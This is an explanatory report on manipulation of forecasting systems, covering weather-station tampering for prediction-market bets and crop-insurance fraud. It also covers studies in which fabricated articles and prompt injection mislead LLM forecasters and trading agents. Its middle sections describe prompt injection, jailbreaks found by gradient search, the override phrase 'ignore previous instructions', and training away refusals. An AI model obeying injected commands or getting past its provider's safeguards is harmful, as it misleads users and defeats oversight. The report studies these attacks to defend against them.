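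The popular story that someone used a hairdryer is a conjecture from members of Infoclimat's forum. Paul Marquis, a meteorologist, considers a heating device such as a hairdryer the most plausible explanation. Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) also raises the possibilities of a lighter and a lucky coincidence, and bettors have suggested a laser and boiling water. The sensor would not have been difficult to reach. Clubic describes a station next to a public road, with a fence one metre high and no security camera pointing at it. Someone has since padlocked the shelter that houses the sensor.

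Nobody has shown publicly that the winners caused the spikes. The first winner's account was only two days old, which is suspicious but doesn't show who owned it or whether the owner was at the airport.

### The investigation so far

On 19 April, Polymarket began settling its Paris bets with temperature readings from another airport, Le Bourget. It made no public announcement and did not reverse the payouts, Ta Nea reports. Critics objected that the bets still depended on a single source. Adding a second thermometer to the contract would have helped more than replacing the first, because a fraudster would have had to tamper with two sites at once.

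The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on 4 May and assigned it to OFAC, the French police office for cybercrime, according to *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026) by ANJ, the French gambling regulator. On 16 July, ANJ ordered internet providers to block Polymarket's website, which it considers illegal advertising for unlicensed gambling. ANJ mentioned the weather bets and complained that Polymarket did not check the identity of its French and European users, which makes winners harder to trace.

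Polymarket challenged the block in August, according to Boursorama's *Paris sur la météo, les guerres, la politique*. Visitors in France see "Illegal website" instead of the bets, according to Mint's *Polymarket has its sights set on breaking into Europe*. The authorities do not appear to have announced any arrest or charge over the thermometer.

### A good forecast with a false outcome

In the Paris case, traders who expected a high of 18 °C on 6 April had apparently forecast the weather correctly, but they lost because the recorded high was false. The attacks described so far instead make the forecast itself wrong.

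The readings could still have affected forecasts indirectly. Users of the data had a warning from Météo-France's complaint, but if both spikes stayed in the archive, the station's average daily high for April would be about 0.2 °C too warm. That error might slightly skew a model trained on that station alone, but would hardly affect a global one.

The more immediate risk was to aircraft. Hallali pointed out that crews use the temperature to calculate take-off distance and climb rate and to decide whether to de-ice. A falsely warm reading generally makes the take-off calculation more cautious, because warm air gives wings less lift and engines less thrust. But it could be dangerous near freezing, when a crew might wrongly decide not to de-ice.

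### Prediction markets as a motive

Betting gives people a reason to falsify weather data even if no company or government would gain from it. The two Paris contracts attracted about $1.4 million in bets, more than twice the usual volume for each day. Helhoski and VanderKnyff counted about 500 active weather markets on Polymarket and more than 100 on Kalshi, a US competitor. Kalshi's climate and weather trading is on course for $1.1 billion a year, according to a company press release cited in *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co* (Gil, 2026).

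In August 2026, Kalshi agreed to use data from The Weather Company, which runs The Weather Channel's app, to settle some of these bets. Claims Journal's *Kalshi Weather Odds Are Coming to a Weather App Near You* (2026) describes the agreement as a way to strengthen the data behind the contracts. How well it protects against tampering depends on whether each result still comes from a single instrument. A trader who can change the measurement doesn't need inside information, so the risk remains even if the markets are nearly impossible to insider trade, as the headline of Gil's article claims. The Weather Company will also show Kalshi's odds in its app, so a manipulated market price could mislead people who use the app only to check the weather.

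Bettors may also pressure whoever reports an outcome. The Bloomberg report mentions an Israeli journalist who says Polymarket users pressed him to change a story about missile strikes near Jerusalem. US senators have raised the more serious possibility that people who bet on wildfires might start one. Comparing several instruments would not expose that kind of fraud, because they would all correctly record a real fire.

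False opinion polls can also mislead forecasters. In August 2026, a 21-year-old man published invented polls on the Los Angeles mayoral race and elections in Wisconsin and Nevada under the name of a made-up company. Several news organisations reported the figures as genuine, and the mayor of Los Angeles shared one of the polls, before the Los Angeles Times exposed the hoax. The man called it a social experiment and denied placing any related bets. According to Boise State Public Radio's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (2026), Kalshi found no such bets, while Polymarket was still checking its anonymous overseas platform.

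There is no sign that the polls changed a published election forecast, but they could have. In a model that averages ten polls with equal weight, one false poll that overstates a candidate's lead by 10 points would raise the forecast lead by 1 point. With only two polls, it would raise the lead by 5 points. Forecasts for local elections with few polls are therefore easier to distort, as are temperature estimates where thermometers are sparse.

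### Rain gauges and crop insurance

The earlier case most similar to the one in Paris involved rain gauges in Colorado and Kansas. A federal insurance programme pays ranchers when rainfall in their area is well below its long-term average. The insurer bases payments on an index that estimates rainfall in each square of a grid from nearby gauges, rather than on inspections of the ranchers' pastures.

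According to the US Department of Justice, two Colorado ranchers conspired with others in 2016 and 2017 to make gauges record too little rain. The methods included filling gauges with silicone, cutting their wires, and covering them with pie tins or cake pans. The two men pleaded guilty and agreed to pay about $6.6 million in restitution and civil settlements. Unlike an error in a data file, the damage left physical evidence.

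A simplified example shows how one gauge can trigger a payment. Suppose that the index is the average of four gauges, that rainfall is normal, and that a policy pays when the index is below 90% of normal. If someone seals one gauge so that it records nothing, the index falls to 75%. The share of the insured amount that the policy pays is then

(90 − 75) / 90 ≈ 17%

The index predicts only in a loose sense, since it estimates rain that has already fallen between the gauges. But weather services make similar estimates when they set the starting conditions for a forecast, and a gauge that records too little rain could distort both estimates. The known motive was the insurance money, and no one has linked the tampering to an inaccurate weather forecast.

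### False news and trading programs

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Shares in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, lost about $136 billion in value within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The news agency and the White House denied the story. A hacker group that supported the Syrian government claimed responsibility, and in 2016 US prosecutors charged two Syrian men over the group's attacks.

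Many commentators blamed programs that read the news and trade on it. The speed of the fall makes this plausible, but human traders also read Twitter, and programs that only follow prices would have started selling once the market began to fall. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much each group contributed to the fall. It is also unknown whether anyone connected with the hackers made money.

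On 7 April 2025, a false headline briefly drove up US stock prices. It claimed that Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, had said the president was considering a 90-day pause in tariffs for every country except China. The claim spread on the social media site X, and CNBC and Reuters repeated it. The S&P 500 went from a loss of more than 4% to a gain of more than 3%, then fell back after the White House called the story fake.

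The headline seems to have come from a real television interview in which Hassett did not announce a pause, so it may have been a mistake rather than an attack. Anyone who bought before it spread and sold near the peak would have profited, but there is no public evidence that anyone planned this. The role of automated trading is again unclear. Two days later, Trump did announce a 90-day pause on many of the tariffs. A model trained on that week's headlines and prices might therefore have learned to treat the false report as a useful signal.

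Both stories were written in plain sentences that would fool a person as easily as a program. Nobody had to search for the wording that would most affect a particular model, as researchers did in the tweet experiment.

### Spoofing by computer program

Spoofing, or placing orders with the intent to cancel them, comes closest to the laboratory attacks on trading models. In 2015, a Chicago jury convicted the commodities trader Michael Coscia in the first criminal trial under the 2010 US ban on spoofing. A judge later sentenced him to three years in prison.

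Coscia paid a programmer to write software that placed a small order he wanted filled and larger decoy orders on the other side of the market. The decoys moved the price towards the small order. The software cancelled them after a fraction of a second, or as soon as someone accepted the small order or part of a decoy. It then did the same in the other direction, so Coscia could buy low and sell high. He made about $1.4 million in roughly ten weeks in 2011.

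His order records helped convict him. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, about 36% of his small orders led to trades, compared with 0.08% of his large ones, according to the federal appeals court that upheld the conviction in 2017. Honest traders also cancel many orders, but their small and large orders rarely differ this much in how often they lead to trades. The programmer's testimony about the software's purpose helped prove intent.

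Other firms' trading programs reacted to the decoys, so predictive models were probably involved. But Coscia's software followed fixed rules that relied on how traders and programs usually react to large orders. It did not use another firm's model, or a surrogate, to calculate which orders would do the most damage.

### Overstated wind-farm forecasts

In Britain, wind farms tell the grid operator in advance how much power they expect to produce. When the network can't carry it all, the operator pays some of them to produce less. The payment depends on the gap between the expected output and the reduced output, so a company can gain by overstating its forecast. For example, if a farm expects 80 megawatts but declares 100, and the operator tells it to shut down, it is paid for an extra 20 megawatts that it would never have produced.

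Bloomberg reported in 2024 that 40 of the 121 British wind farms it analyzed had overstated their forecast output by at least 10% on average. Its reporters compared the companies' forecasts with the power they delivered when the grid operator had not restricted their output. Bloomberg estimated that the overstatement had cost consumers about £51 million extra since 2018.

This doesn't prove that the companies lied, because wind is hard to predict and a poor model can forecast too high for years. Stronger evidence of manipulation would be forecasts that were accurate on ordinary days but too high when a payment was likely. The false information would then be the forecast itself, supplied by the company that benefits. A company could run an accurate model, ignore the result and declare a higher number, and protecting the model would not prevent that.

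### Interference and damage in war

Armed conflict can corrupt weather data without anyone intending to change a forecast. Since 2022, interference with satellite navigation has been common around the Baltic, the Black Sea and the eastern Mediterranean, largely because armed forces are trying to disrupt drones and missiles. Airliners in these regions measure temperature and wind and send the readings to weather services. If false signals give an aircraft the wrong position, an accurate temperature reading can be recorded at the wrong location.

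Wind reports have a further weakness, because an aircraft usually works out the wind from its own motion:

wind = velocity over the ground − velocity through the air

If interference makes the recorded ground speed 10 metres per second too high, a tailwind will seem 10 metres per second too strong. Many aircraft also navigate with motion sensors that don't need satellites, which limits the error. Weather services can compare the aircraft's reports with a short-range forecast and discard those that disagree, but this leaves fewer observations in a region where others may already be missing.

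Civil flights over Ukraine stopped when Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022, which ended most aircraft weather reports from Ukrainian airspace. Fighting and occupation also damaged weather stations or cut them off. Missing data usually do less harm than the same amount of false data, because the assimilation system relies more on other observations and the earlier forecast when data are missing. Weather services can estimate the general effect of the loss by running test forecasts without similar observations, but it is hard to say which bad forecasts the war caused.

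### No known optimised attack

No documented real attack appears to have used a perturbation optimised against a forecasting model, as the GenCast and order-book experiments did. The Paris bets and the crop insurance payments each depended on official readings, so profiting from false readings required no knowledge of neural networks. The 2013 hackers needed only the password to an account that traders trusted. Coscia's program was more technical, but it exploited a reaction that traders had known about for decades.

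Omni's *Experter varnar* cites an MIT Technology Review article that links a rising risk of weather-data sabotage to both prediction markets and the move to AI forecasting. The cases so far support the link to prediction markets much better than the link to AI. Betting has already given someone a likely reason to tamper with a thermometer, but there is no publicly known attack on a weather forecast that resulted from the use of AI models.

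The record is also biased towards crude attacks, because they are the easiest to notice. Hallali's phone alerted him to a jump of more than 3 °C, but it probably would not have done so if twenty stations had each been wrong by 0.2 °C. A trading firm that discovered a subtle attack might not report it, to protect its reputation and its model. Some optimised attacks could therefore have gone unnoticed or unreported. But they would require more skill and access than blocking a rain gauge, and few people have much reason to try them while simple fraud is profitable.

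## How do these threats differ from those to generative models?

Forecasting models and generative models share many weaknesses. An attacker can poison the training data of either, plant a backdoor in the model, or test whether a particular record was used to train it. They differ most clearly in their input. Most forecasting models take in only data, which an attacker can falsify. A chatbot takes in data and instructions as one stream of text, so an attacker who can add data can also add commands. Newer systems that read the news to make forecasts, or trade on what they read, are vulnerable to both false data and inserted commands.

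### NIST's two lists

The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues lists attacks on predictive and generative AI separately in its index. The table compares the main entries.

| Attack | Predictive list | Generative list |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning of the training data or the model | Yes | Yes |
| Backdoors | Yes | Yes |
| Membership inference | Yes | Yes |
| Recovery of training data | Yes, as "reconstruction" | Yes, as "data extraction" |
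| Evasion (input manipulation) | Yes | No |
| Model extraction | Yes | No |
| Costly queries that slow the model down | Yes | No |
| Prompt injection | No | Yes |
| Theft of the developer's instructions | No | Yes |
| Misuse | No | Yes |

Prompt injection means adding text that overrides a developer's instructions to a language model. It works because the model receives those instructions, the user's question and any documents together, with no reliable boundary between commands and material to read. The user can type the text (direct prompt injection), or someone else can hide it in a web page or document that the system later reads (indirect prompt injection). Vassilev and colleagues compare prompt injection to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database runs text from a web form as a command.

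Misuse means getting round the limits a provider has set on a model, for example to get help with a crime. A jailbreak is a prompt that does this. People who can retrain a model may also be able to train away its refusals.

### Different systems or different researchers?

Some gaps in the table come from inconsistent naming rather than differences in the threats. Model extraction is missing from the generative list, but the same document includes it in its text and its diagram of attacks on generative AI. The diagram also includes attacks that increase a generative model's computation, which closely resemble the computation-heavy queries on the predictive list. Evasion is missing too, but NIST's summary of the document includes it among the attacks on generative AI. In June 2025, NIST also reported an error on the first page of the index by Vassilev and colleagues, so the exact wording of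 the lists may not be reliable.

Attacks on predictive and generative models can use the same mathematics. Some jailbreaks use gradients to find a string of text that makes a chatbot begin its reply with "Sure", a sign that it may go on to answer a forbidden request. Vassilev and colleagues compare these methods to evasion, and some of the methods come from earlier attacks on text classifiers.

Prompt injection reflects a real difference between the systems. A false temperature reading of 24 °C can distort a forecast, but it can't contain a command to ignore the other thermometers. Misuse also fits generative models better, because most forecasting models have no forbidden outputs. Someone could plan an arson attack using an accurate wind forecast, but they wouldn't have to bypass any restriction to see it. Cisco, which employs two of the taxonomy's authors, describes misuse as unique to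 generative models.

Prompt injection works only on models that follow written instructions, and misuse is possible only when a provider forbids some outputs. Neither condition depends on whether the output is a prediction. A chatbot asked to forecast an election, for example, meets both.

The gap has widened because researchers have focused on different problems. According to *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (2025), a study of energy forecasting, most defences for language models filter harmful content and don't protect against attacks on numerical forecasts. Lu and Zhang (2026) note in *The Corroboration Illusion* that researchers who had attacked language models that look up documents tried to produce a wrong answer or a changed opinion, and didn't measure the effect on a probability. As a result, neither group of researchers paid much attention to systems that use language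 models to forecast until recently.

### How the two kinds of system compare

The table compares a typical forecasting model that takes in only numbers with a typical chatbot.

| Question | Forecasting model | Generative model |
|---|---|---|
| What does the attacker write to? | Measurements, prices, orders or past records | Prompts, web pages, documents or training text |
| What counts as a wrong output? | A number far from the outcome, or one the attacker chose | False, harmful or secret text, or an action nobody authorised |
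| Does an outcome later reveal the error? | Usually, but often after people have acted | Sometimes, as when code fails to run, but many answers have no later test |
| Who suffers the harm? | Anyone affected by decisions that rely on the forecast | The user, the provider, or other people whom the output harms |
| Who can reach the input? | Few people for a satellite, almost anyone for a share price | Anyone with an account, or anyone who can publish a page that the system reads |
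| Can the user be the attacker? | Sometimes, as when a company overstates its own forecast | Often, and always in misuse |
| How far does one error spread? | To everyone who uses the same forecast | Often to one conversation, but further if many systems read the same page |

The kind of input affects what an attacker has to hide. Someone who alters temperature readings has to stay fairly close to the true values, whereas a false news story can describe a takeover that never happened, as long as it is plausible.

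A chatbot provider has to distrust its users, because any of them might try a jailbreak. A weather service can usually trust the people who read its forecasts, but it has to be careful about where its data come from. A trading firm has to be even more careful about its data, because its competitors' orders appear in the order book that its model reads.

Errors also spread differently. If 200 companies use the same forecast of electricity demand, one successful attack misleads them all in the same direction. They may all try to buy power in the same hour, which drives up the price. A jailbreak usually affects only the conversation in which someone types it, although that person may use the result to harm many others. Indirect prompt injection is closer to the forecasting case, since one page can mislead every system that reads it.

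### Are narrow outputs safer?

Predictive systems are in some ways safer than generative models because their outputs are so limited. A temperature model can't write malicious software or reveal a password, and a simple check can reject a forecast of −60 °C for Paris.

However, a single number can trigger a trade or an evacuation. Suppose a town evacuates whenever the forecast river level is above 5 metres. If an attacker lowers a forecast of 5.2 metres to 4.9, the town would not evacuate. The change is only 6%, and a check for impossible values would not catch it. Wind turbines that shut down above a certain wind speed are vulnerable in the same way. In both cases, the effect depends on whether the change crosses the threshold, and an attacker who knows the threshold also knows how small a change is enough.

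Narrow outputs are also easier to act on automatically. A program can compare a predicted river level with a threshold without human involvement, while someone usually has to read a chatbot's answer before acting on it. A narrow output therefore limits the kinds of harm a system can cause, but not how severe that harm can be.

### Do later outcomes expose attacks?

People can compare each forecast with what happened, and it is often claimed that this brings attacks on forecasting models to light. Being able to make this comparison is an advantage over much generative AI. For example, no later measurement can show whether a chatbot summarized a long contract correctly.

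An attack on a forecasting model can be hard to detect because forecasts also fail without an attacker. Suppose a flood service misses 100 of 1,000 floods through ordinary error, and an attacker suppresses the warning for one more. An investigator would have good reason to suspect the weather model or a broken gauge first, and might never look for an intruder.

Financial forecasts are even harder to judge in this way. *A Review of Large Language Models for Stock Price Forecasting* (2026) notes that the relationship between news tone and later share prices can reverse when market conditions change. A model trained mainly on news from before 2022 is likely to do poorly on later news, even without an attacker. The review also finds that most such systems don't control for source quality.

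People may also discover a manipulated forecast too late to prevent harm. A false flood warning causes a needless evacuation, and everyone knows within days that the flood didn't come. If an attacker suppresses a true warning, people discover the error when the flood arrives. The outcome can help investigators and improve the next forecast, but by then people have lost the hours in which they could have left.

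### Forecasters built from generative models

For security purposes, GenCast is a predictive system, even though it uses diffusion, a generative technique. It has no written instructions for an attacker to override and no forecasts it is forbidden to produce, so prompt injection and misuse hardly apply to it.

Some developers use language models to forecast numbers. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting* (2024) tested TimeGPT, a large pre-trained forecaster, and LLMTime, a method that has a general language model continue a series of numbers. It ran LLMTime with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, LLaMa and Mistral. Small changes to the input numbers, chosen by estimating the gradient, caused much larger errors than random noise of similar strength. These attacks are ordinary input manipulation, and the language models' ability to understand language did not protect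 them.

A system that passes numbers to a language model as text could also be vulnerable to prompt injection if an attacker can put words in a data field. Software that accepts only numbers would prevent this, but an attacker could still enter false numbers.

### Forecasters that read the news

Other systems give a language model a question, such as whether a central bank will cut interest rates in June, and let it search for recent articles before it answers with a probability. An attacker can mislead such a system with one invented article. The article doesn't need to contain commands, so a filter that looks for prompt injection wouldn't detect it.

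Lu and Zhang tested this on 500 questions from prediction websites whose answers were already known. Their three forecasters used small language models and searched 17.4 million real news articles, to which the researchers added false ones. A single false article moved 56% of the forecasts it contradicted across the 50% mark, and ten moved 89%. Part of this effect was noise, since 12% of forecasts switched sides when the researchers reran one of the forecasters. Five balanced articles moved 30% of forecasts from "no" to "yes", compared with 74% for five false ones.

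The three forecasters in this test were not very good to begin with. Giving every question a 15% chance of "yes", the share that ended that way, would have scored better than any of them. A forecaster with little skill may be easier to mislead, so the results might not apply to better systems.

In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) addressed this doubt by testing newer models, including GPT-5.6, Grok 4.20 and Claude Sonnet 5. They wrote a false article for each of 183 questions about shares and 308 about sports, politics and the economy. When they placed the article first among five passages, it reversed 82% of the forecasts it opposed on shares and 74% of those on the other topics. Running the system again without the article reversed 17% of share forecasts. A real article in the same position changed 22% of decisions about shares, compared with 64% for the false one.

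In practice, the system also has to find the article. The researchers compared a forecaster that searches once with versions of two leading systems, the AIA Forecaster and xAI's Grok-based system. Both leading systems run many searches and combine several forecasts. The table shows how often each forecaster found the false article by itself, and how many opposing forecasts then switched to the attacker's side.

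| System | Shares: found the article | Shares: forecasts reversed | Politics: found the article | Politics: forecasts reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | 17% | 33% | 33% | 31% |
| AIA Forecaster | 88% | 33% | 98% | 63% |
| Grok system | 90% | 41% | 97% | 74% |

The advanced systems were more likely to find the lie because they researched more thoroughly. The harm is clear for politics but less clear for shares, because about 20% of the single-search forecasts reversed even when the article never reached the model, and the AIA Forecaster did no worse overall than the simple system.

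The 90% figures may also be higher than they would be in real use. Zhang and Stadie rebuilt both systems from published descriptions and replaced their web search with archives of a few thousand passages, where few other passages could be retrieved instead of a false article. A larger archive is not necessarily safer, though. In Lu and Zhang's test, the forecasters retrieved 84% of the false articles from among millions of others.

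### Why the models believe the article

A language model can't check an event that happened after its training ended. When Zhang and Stadie asked four models whether individual passages were invented, the models flagged 98% of the false ones but also 46% of the real ones. When told that exactly one of five passages was false, the models identified it 94% of the time, but a real forecaster wouldn't have that hint.

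The AIA Forecaster includes a supervising model that reviews the other forecasts. In 29% of attacked runs, it flagged the event as having only one source or being missing from other coverage. This rarely helped, because the supervising model's forecast replaces the average only when its confidence is high.

In a test with 41 questions about shares, contradictory evidence made the models less cautious. When the researchers added two false articles that pointed in opposite directions, the percentage of forecasts too close to zero to act on fell from 68% to 31%. The models usually mentioned the conflict in their explanations but still made a firm forecast.

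Lu and Zhang found that the same articles had almost exactly the same effect whether they were labeled as coming from a major news agency or an obscure website. Stricter selection of articles led to a larger share of false ones. One forecaster kept up to ten articles per question, of which about four were false, while a more selective one kept up to five, of which nearly four were false, because the invented articles matched the question better than real news did.

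### When accuracy hides the attack

The experiment by Zhang and Stadie also shows how little an average error may reveal. Without the attack, the forecasters predicted the direction of share prices correctly 48% of the time. With it, they were right 52% of the time, which is not a meaningful difference. But when the false article happened to point the right way, accuracy was 86%, and when it pointed the wrong way, accuracy was 15%. If q is the share of cases in which the attacker's chosen direction turns out to be right, overall accuracy is about

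A = 0.86·q + 0.15·(1 − q)

In the experiment, q was 0.52. The researchers had chosen the directions without knowing the outcomes, so the attacker and the forecasts were both right about half the time. A user who checked only the average would not notice that the attacker was choosing most of the user's bets.

The attack would be easier to notice if the attacker were usually wrong. With q at 0.25, accuracy would fall to about 33%, and about a hundred independent forecasts would be enough to reveal the drop. Comparing forecasts with later outcomes can therefore expose an attacker who keeps pushing them away from the truth, but not one who pushes them in whatever direction is profitable that day.

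An attack can even lower a forecaster's measured error. Most of Lu and Zhang's questions resolved to "no". They measured error with the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability of "yes" and y is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". False articles arguing for "yes" raised one forecaster's error from 0.250 to 0.451, while articles arguing for "no" lowered it to 0.217.

### Agents that trade on what they read

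A trading agent acts on its own conclusions, so it can lose money before anyone reviews its reasoning. In 2026, the US broker Robinhood began letting customers connect outside AI agents to their accounts, and *Fake News, Real Crashes* reports that Interactive Brokers and Public.com have followed. Such an agent has the weaknesses of both a price forecaster, because it relies on market data, and a language model, because it reads text.

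In that study, invented news misled trading agents in 62% of trials, while prompt injection worked in only 14%. A command such as "ignore previous instructions" conflicts with the agent's task, while a report that a chief executive has been arrested is the kind of information the agent is supposed to act on. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because one of the four types of command tried to misuse tools that the agent didn't have. Without that type, prompt injection worked in 16% of trials. The researchers also wrote the commands by hand, and an attacker who refined them against the agent might do better.

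The main tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and counted any change in the agent's decision as a success. Larger models resisted some of the attacks. GPT-4o ignored invented technical indicators that contradicted the real ones, but changed its decision in 93% of trials with false reports of an arrest or resignation. GPT-5 changed its decision 45% of the time across five of the strongest attacks.

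The effect also depended on what the agent already planned to do. Invented indicators changed 91% of decisions when the agent would otherwise have done nothing, but only 12% when it was about to buy. This makes it harder to predict how widely one false item would affect trading. The researchers estimate that a false item makes an agent with $20,000 to spend trade about $16,000 of shares, so 1,000 such agents reacting alike would trade about $16 million. But their results also show that agents with different models, instructions and holdings wouldn't all react alike.

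An attack that changes a decision doesn't always lose the victim money. In a two-month simulation with six shares, repeated false good news left the victim an average of $1,309 better off on an account of $10,000, largely because one share did very well. The victim still took risks that someone else had chosen, but would have had little reason to suspect it from the account balance.

*Fake News, Real Crashes* also describes an experiment by Rizvani and colleagues on a system that combined a neural price forecast with a language model's reading of the news. They added look-alike letters and invisible text to one day's headlines, changes a human reader would not have noticed, and lowered the system's annual return by up to 17.7 percentage points. The attack resembles the small perturbations used against predictive models, but it works through text.

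### False prices and false accounts

In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) tested several weak points of trading agents on a month of past US share prices. Each agent started with $5,000. One type chose its own tools and steps, while the other followed a fixed sequence of analysis, decision and trade.

Real news raised the flexible agent's return for the month from 7.8% to 11.6%, and false news reduced it to 5.3%. The researchers conclude that the fixed sequence partly protected the other agent, which earned 5.8% with false news. But they give no result for that agent with real news, and in their other tests it earned about 1% without any attack. The apparent protection may be luck, especially since the test covered only one month.

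In another test, a compromised data service showed the flexible agent a 60% fall in the prices of Microsoft and Apple. The agent spent 78% of its cash on them. The next day, the service showed prices near their former level, and the agent sold everything. On the third day, it made no trades because it wrongly counted nine Apple shares as still in its portfolio. The false prices are a crude form of input manipulation that a comparison with another price feed would have caught. The mistake about the Apple shares is more typical of language models, since a conventional trading program would normally read its holdings from a ledger.

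The worst loss came from falsifying the data the agent received about its own account. The researchers fed the fixed-sequence agent data showing that it always held shares in a certain company. It kept selling shares it didn't have, which brokers allow as a bet on a falling price, and lost about 61% of its money when the price rose. When they fed the flexible agent data showing that it held none, it kept buying, and its return rose from 7.8% to 9.8%. Again, the result depended on what the market did next. This attack requires access to the operator's systems, so it is much less likely than a false article.

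Emergency-response agents, which might draft flood warnings or send out crews, would face similar problems. Falsified river gauge readings could mislead the forecast, a false bulletin could mislead the language model, and a false evacuation record could stop the agent from warning people who are still there. There seem to be no published attacks on such agents, so the trading experiments are the closest evidence. They may understate the harm, because a wrong trade sometimes makes a profit by luck, but a town gains nothing from a missed flood warning.

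## Which defences help, and what do they cost?

The defences with the best record against real tampering are simple, such as a second instrument, a comparison with neighbouring stations, and people who look into odd readings. They do much less against an attacker who makes many small changes at once. Modifying the forecasting model can limit the damage from such attacks, but measured gains range from large to almost nothing, and in some tests the defended model did worse than an ordinary one.

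### Protecting the measurements

Physical security matters most where something valuable, such as a bet or an insurance payment, depends on one instrument's readings, or where a region has few instruments. A locked shelter and a camera are cheap for one station but expensive for thousands, so a weather service could start with the sites where they matter most.

Digital signatures let a forecasting centre detect whether a reading was changed on its way from the station. The station computes a code, the signature, from the reading and its secret key, and the centre checks it with the matching public key. If an intruder changes 18 °C to 22 °C, the check fails. But if someone holds a hairdryer to the thermometer, the station sends a false 22 °C with a valid signature. Signatures also require staff to install and replace keys, and older instruments may not support them.

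A provenance record lists which instrument took a reading, when, and who has corrected or processed it since. It makes false readings easier to remove, though it doesn't stop them. If staff learn that a station was wrong for a week, they can find every dataset and model that used those readings. Customers can also compare a file's hash, a short code computed from its contents, with the published one to see whether anyone has changed the file.

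Operators can detect a disagreement by comparing two sources, but a third helps them settle it. If three thermometers show 18.0, 18.3 and 22.0 °C, their average is 19.4 °C, but their median is 18.3 °C. A single false reading cannot push the median outside the range of the other two. The thermometers should be some distance apart, since one heat source could affect all three if they shared a shelter.

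### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a weather service runs a daily check on 10,000 stations. The check catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of honest stations. If someone has attacked one station, the service can expect about 100 false alarms and 0.9 real ones, so fewer than 1% of the alarms are real. Spending ten minutes on each alarm would take almost 17 hours a day.

The service could add a second check with the same error rates. The table shows the results if the service investigates only when both checks raise an alarm, and if it investigates when either does.

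| Rule | False alarms a day | Chance of catching the attack | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 100 | 90% | 0.9% |
| Both of two independent checks | 1 | 81% | 45% |
| Either of two independent checks | 199 | 99% | 0.5% |

Requiring both makes the workload manageable, but the chance of missing the attack rises from 10% to 19%.

The improvement depends on the checks being independent. Comparing a station with its neighbours and comparing it with the latest forecast could both raise false alarms when a thunderstorm cools a single valley. If the second check wrongly confirms 30% of the first one's false alarms, 30 false alarms remain each day and under 3% of alarms are real. A sensor that detects the shelter door opening would work better alongside the neighbour comparison, because a thunderstorm wouldn't set it off.

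### Many small changes

Suppose the difference between a genuine reading and the value estimated from its neighbours follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 °C. A check with a 1% false-alarm rate then flags differences above about 2.6 °C. It catches 90% of attacks that add 3.9 °C to a reading, but only 2% of those that add 0.5 °C.

An attacker who adds 0.5 °C at each of 100 stations therefore raises the expected number of alarms from 100 to 101. The number normally varies by about ten from day to day, so nobody would notice. Requiring a station to set off two checks makes the attack even harder to detect, because on 24 days out of 25 none of the altered stations would set off both.

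Averaging across stations can reveal a shift that the separate checks miss. Across the 100 altered stations, random differences mostly cancel and leave a typical error of 0.1 °C, so a shift of 0.5 °C stands out. But the service doesn't know which 100 stations were altered, and across all 10,000 the average shift is only 0.005 °C, half the typical random error. The service could instead average by region, manufacturer or network operator, because an intruder would probably reach many stations through something they share. Those averages would also miss an attack that raises some readings and lowers others. A test for extra variation might then help, although the one calculated for the GenCast attack caught only about 3% of the smallest effective perturbations. Averaging also works less well in real weather than in this example, because neighbouring stations tend to err together.

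### Detecting and repairing false electricity data

*Detect, Repair and Audit* tests a system that screens the electricity readings going into a forecasting model. Six small models each examine a different kind of evidence, such as the time of day or the consistency of the forecasts, and a seventh accepts or rejects the data. The best version caught 96.2% of attacks and wrongly rejected 2.2% of clean inputs. A majority vote of the six caught 86.1% and wrongly rejected 10.8%. The seventh model was trained by trial and error. An ordinary neural network in its place did nearly as well, catching 94.8% of attacks and wrongly rejecting 3.4% of clean inputs.

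The published figures imply that attackers altered about four in ten of the test inputs. If they altered one in 1,000, only about 4% of the detector's alarms would be correct. The test also used two existing attack methods, neither designed to evade this detector.

When the system rejects an input, it looks for a similar stretch in the same customer's clean history and uses it to decide how strongly to smooth the suspicious readings. This brought TimeLLM's forecasts 39% to 89% closer to those from clean data, but TimesFM's only 9% to 45%. In all six tests, the repaired readings themselves had a larger reported error than a flat line at the true average, though a few nearly constant stretches may have inflated these errors.

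Repair can also make forecasts worse. In the main test, it made 2.1% of the forecasts more than 1% worse. During rare events such as heat waves, when the operator most needs a good forecast, the share was 9.7%. In these events the system often found no similar stretch in the customer's history. When that happens, it skips the repair and issues a crude forecast that repeats the latest value.

Detection and repair took 8 milliseconds on average and 14.5 at most. The researchers set a limit of 16 milliseconds, based on a standard for power-grid messages, but the message also has to arrive within that time.

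### Keeping false records out of training

Robust fitting reduces the influence of records that don't match the rest. One simple method minimises the sum of absolute errors instead of squared errors. In the earlier example, where one false pair raised φ from 0.5 to 0.81, this method leaves φ at 0.5.

But if the attacker adds the same pair again, φ jumps to 1, which is worse than the 0.88 that least squares would give. Robust methods are often barely affected by false records up to a certain share, called the breakdown point, but can fail badly above it.

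Song and Wang (2025), in *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ0 Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection*, developed a method for cases with many false records. It treats most of any large error as falsification. If r is the error and k is a threshold, the part that remains is

r, if |r| ≤ k; otherwise k² / r

With k at 1, an error of 10 shrinks to 0.1, so the record hardly affects the fit. Song and Wang trained demand models for New England on data from 2013 and 2014 and tested them on 2015. With clean data, the method's average error across ten datasets was 4.10%, practically the same as for ordinary regression. They also report large gains under attack, but only in charts, and the preprint is unfinished, with placeholder text for its conclusion. The method assumes that only the values to be predicted are false. In many forecasting models, a false reading also serves as an input, and this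 kind of robust fitting then offers less protection.

Screening removes suspicious records before training. Its main drawback is that it also removes genuine extremes. Removing the most unusual 1% of days from a two-year record deletes about seven days, which may well include the worst heat wave and the worst storm. The model would then have little data on the days that matter most. A person should therefore review suspicious records before deleting them.

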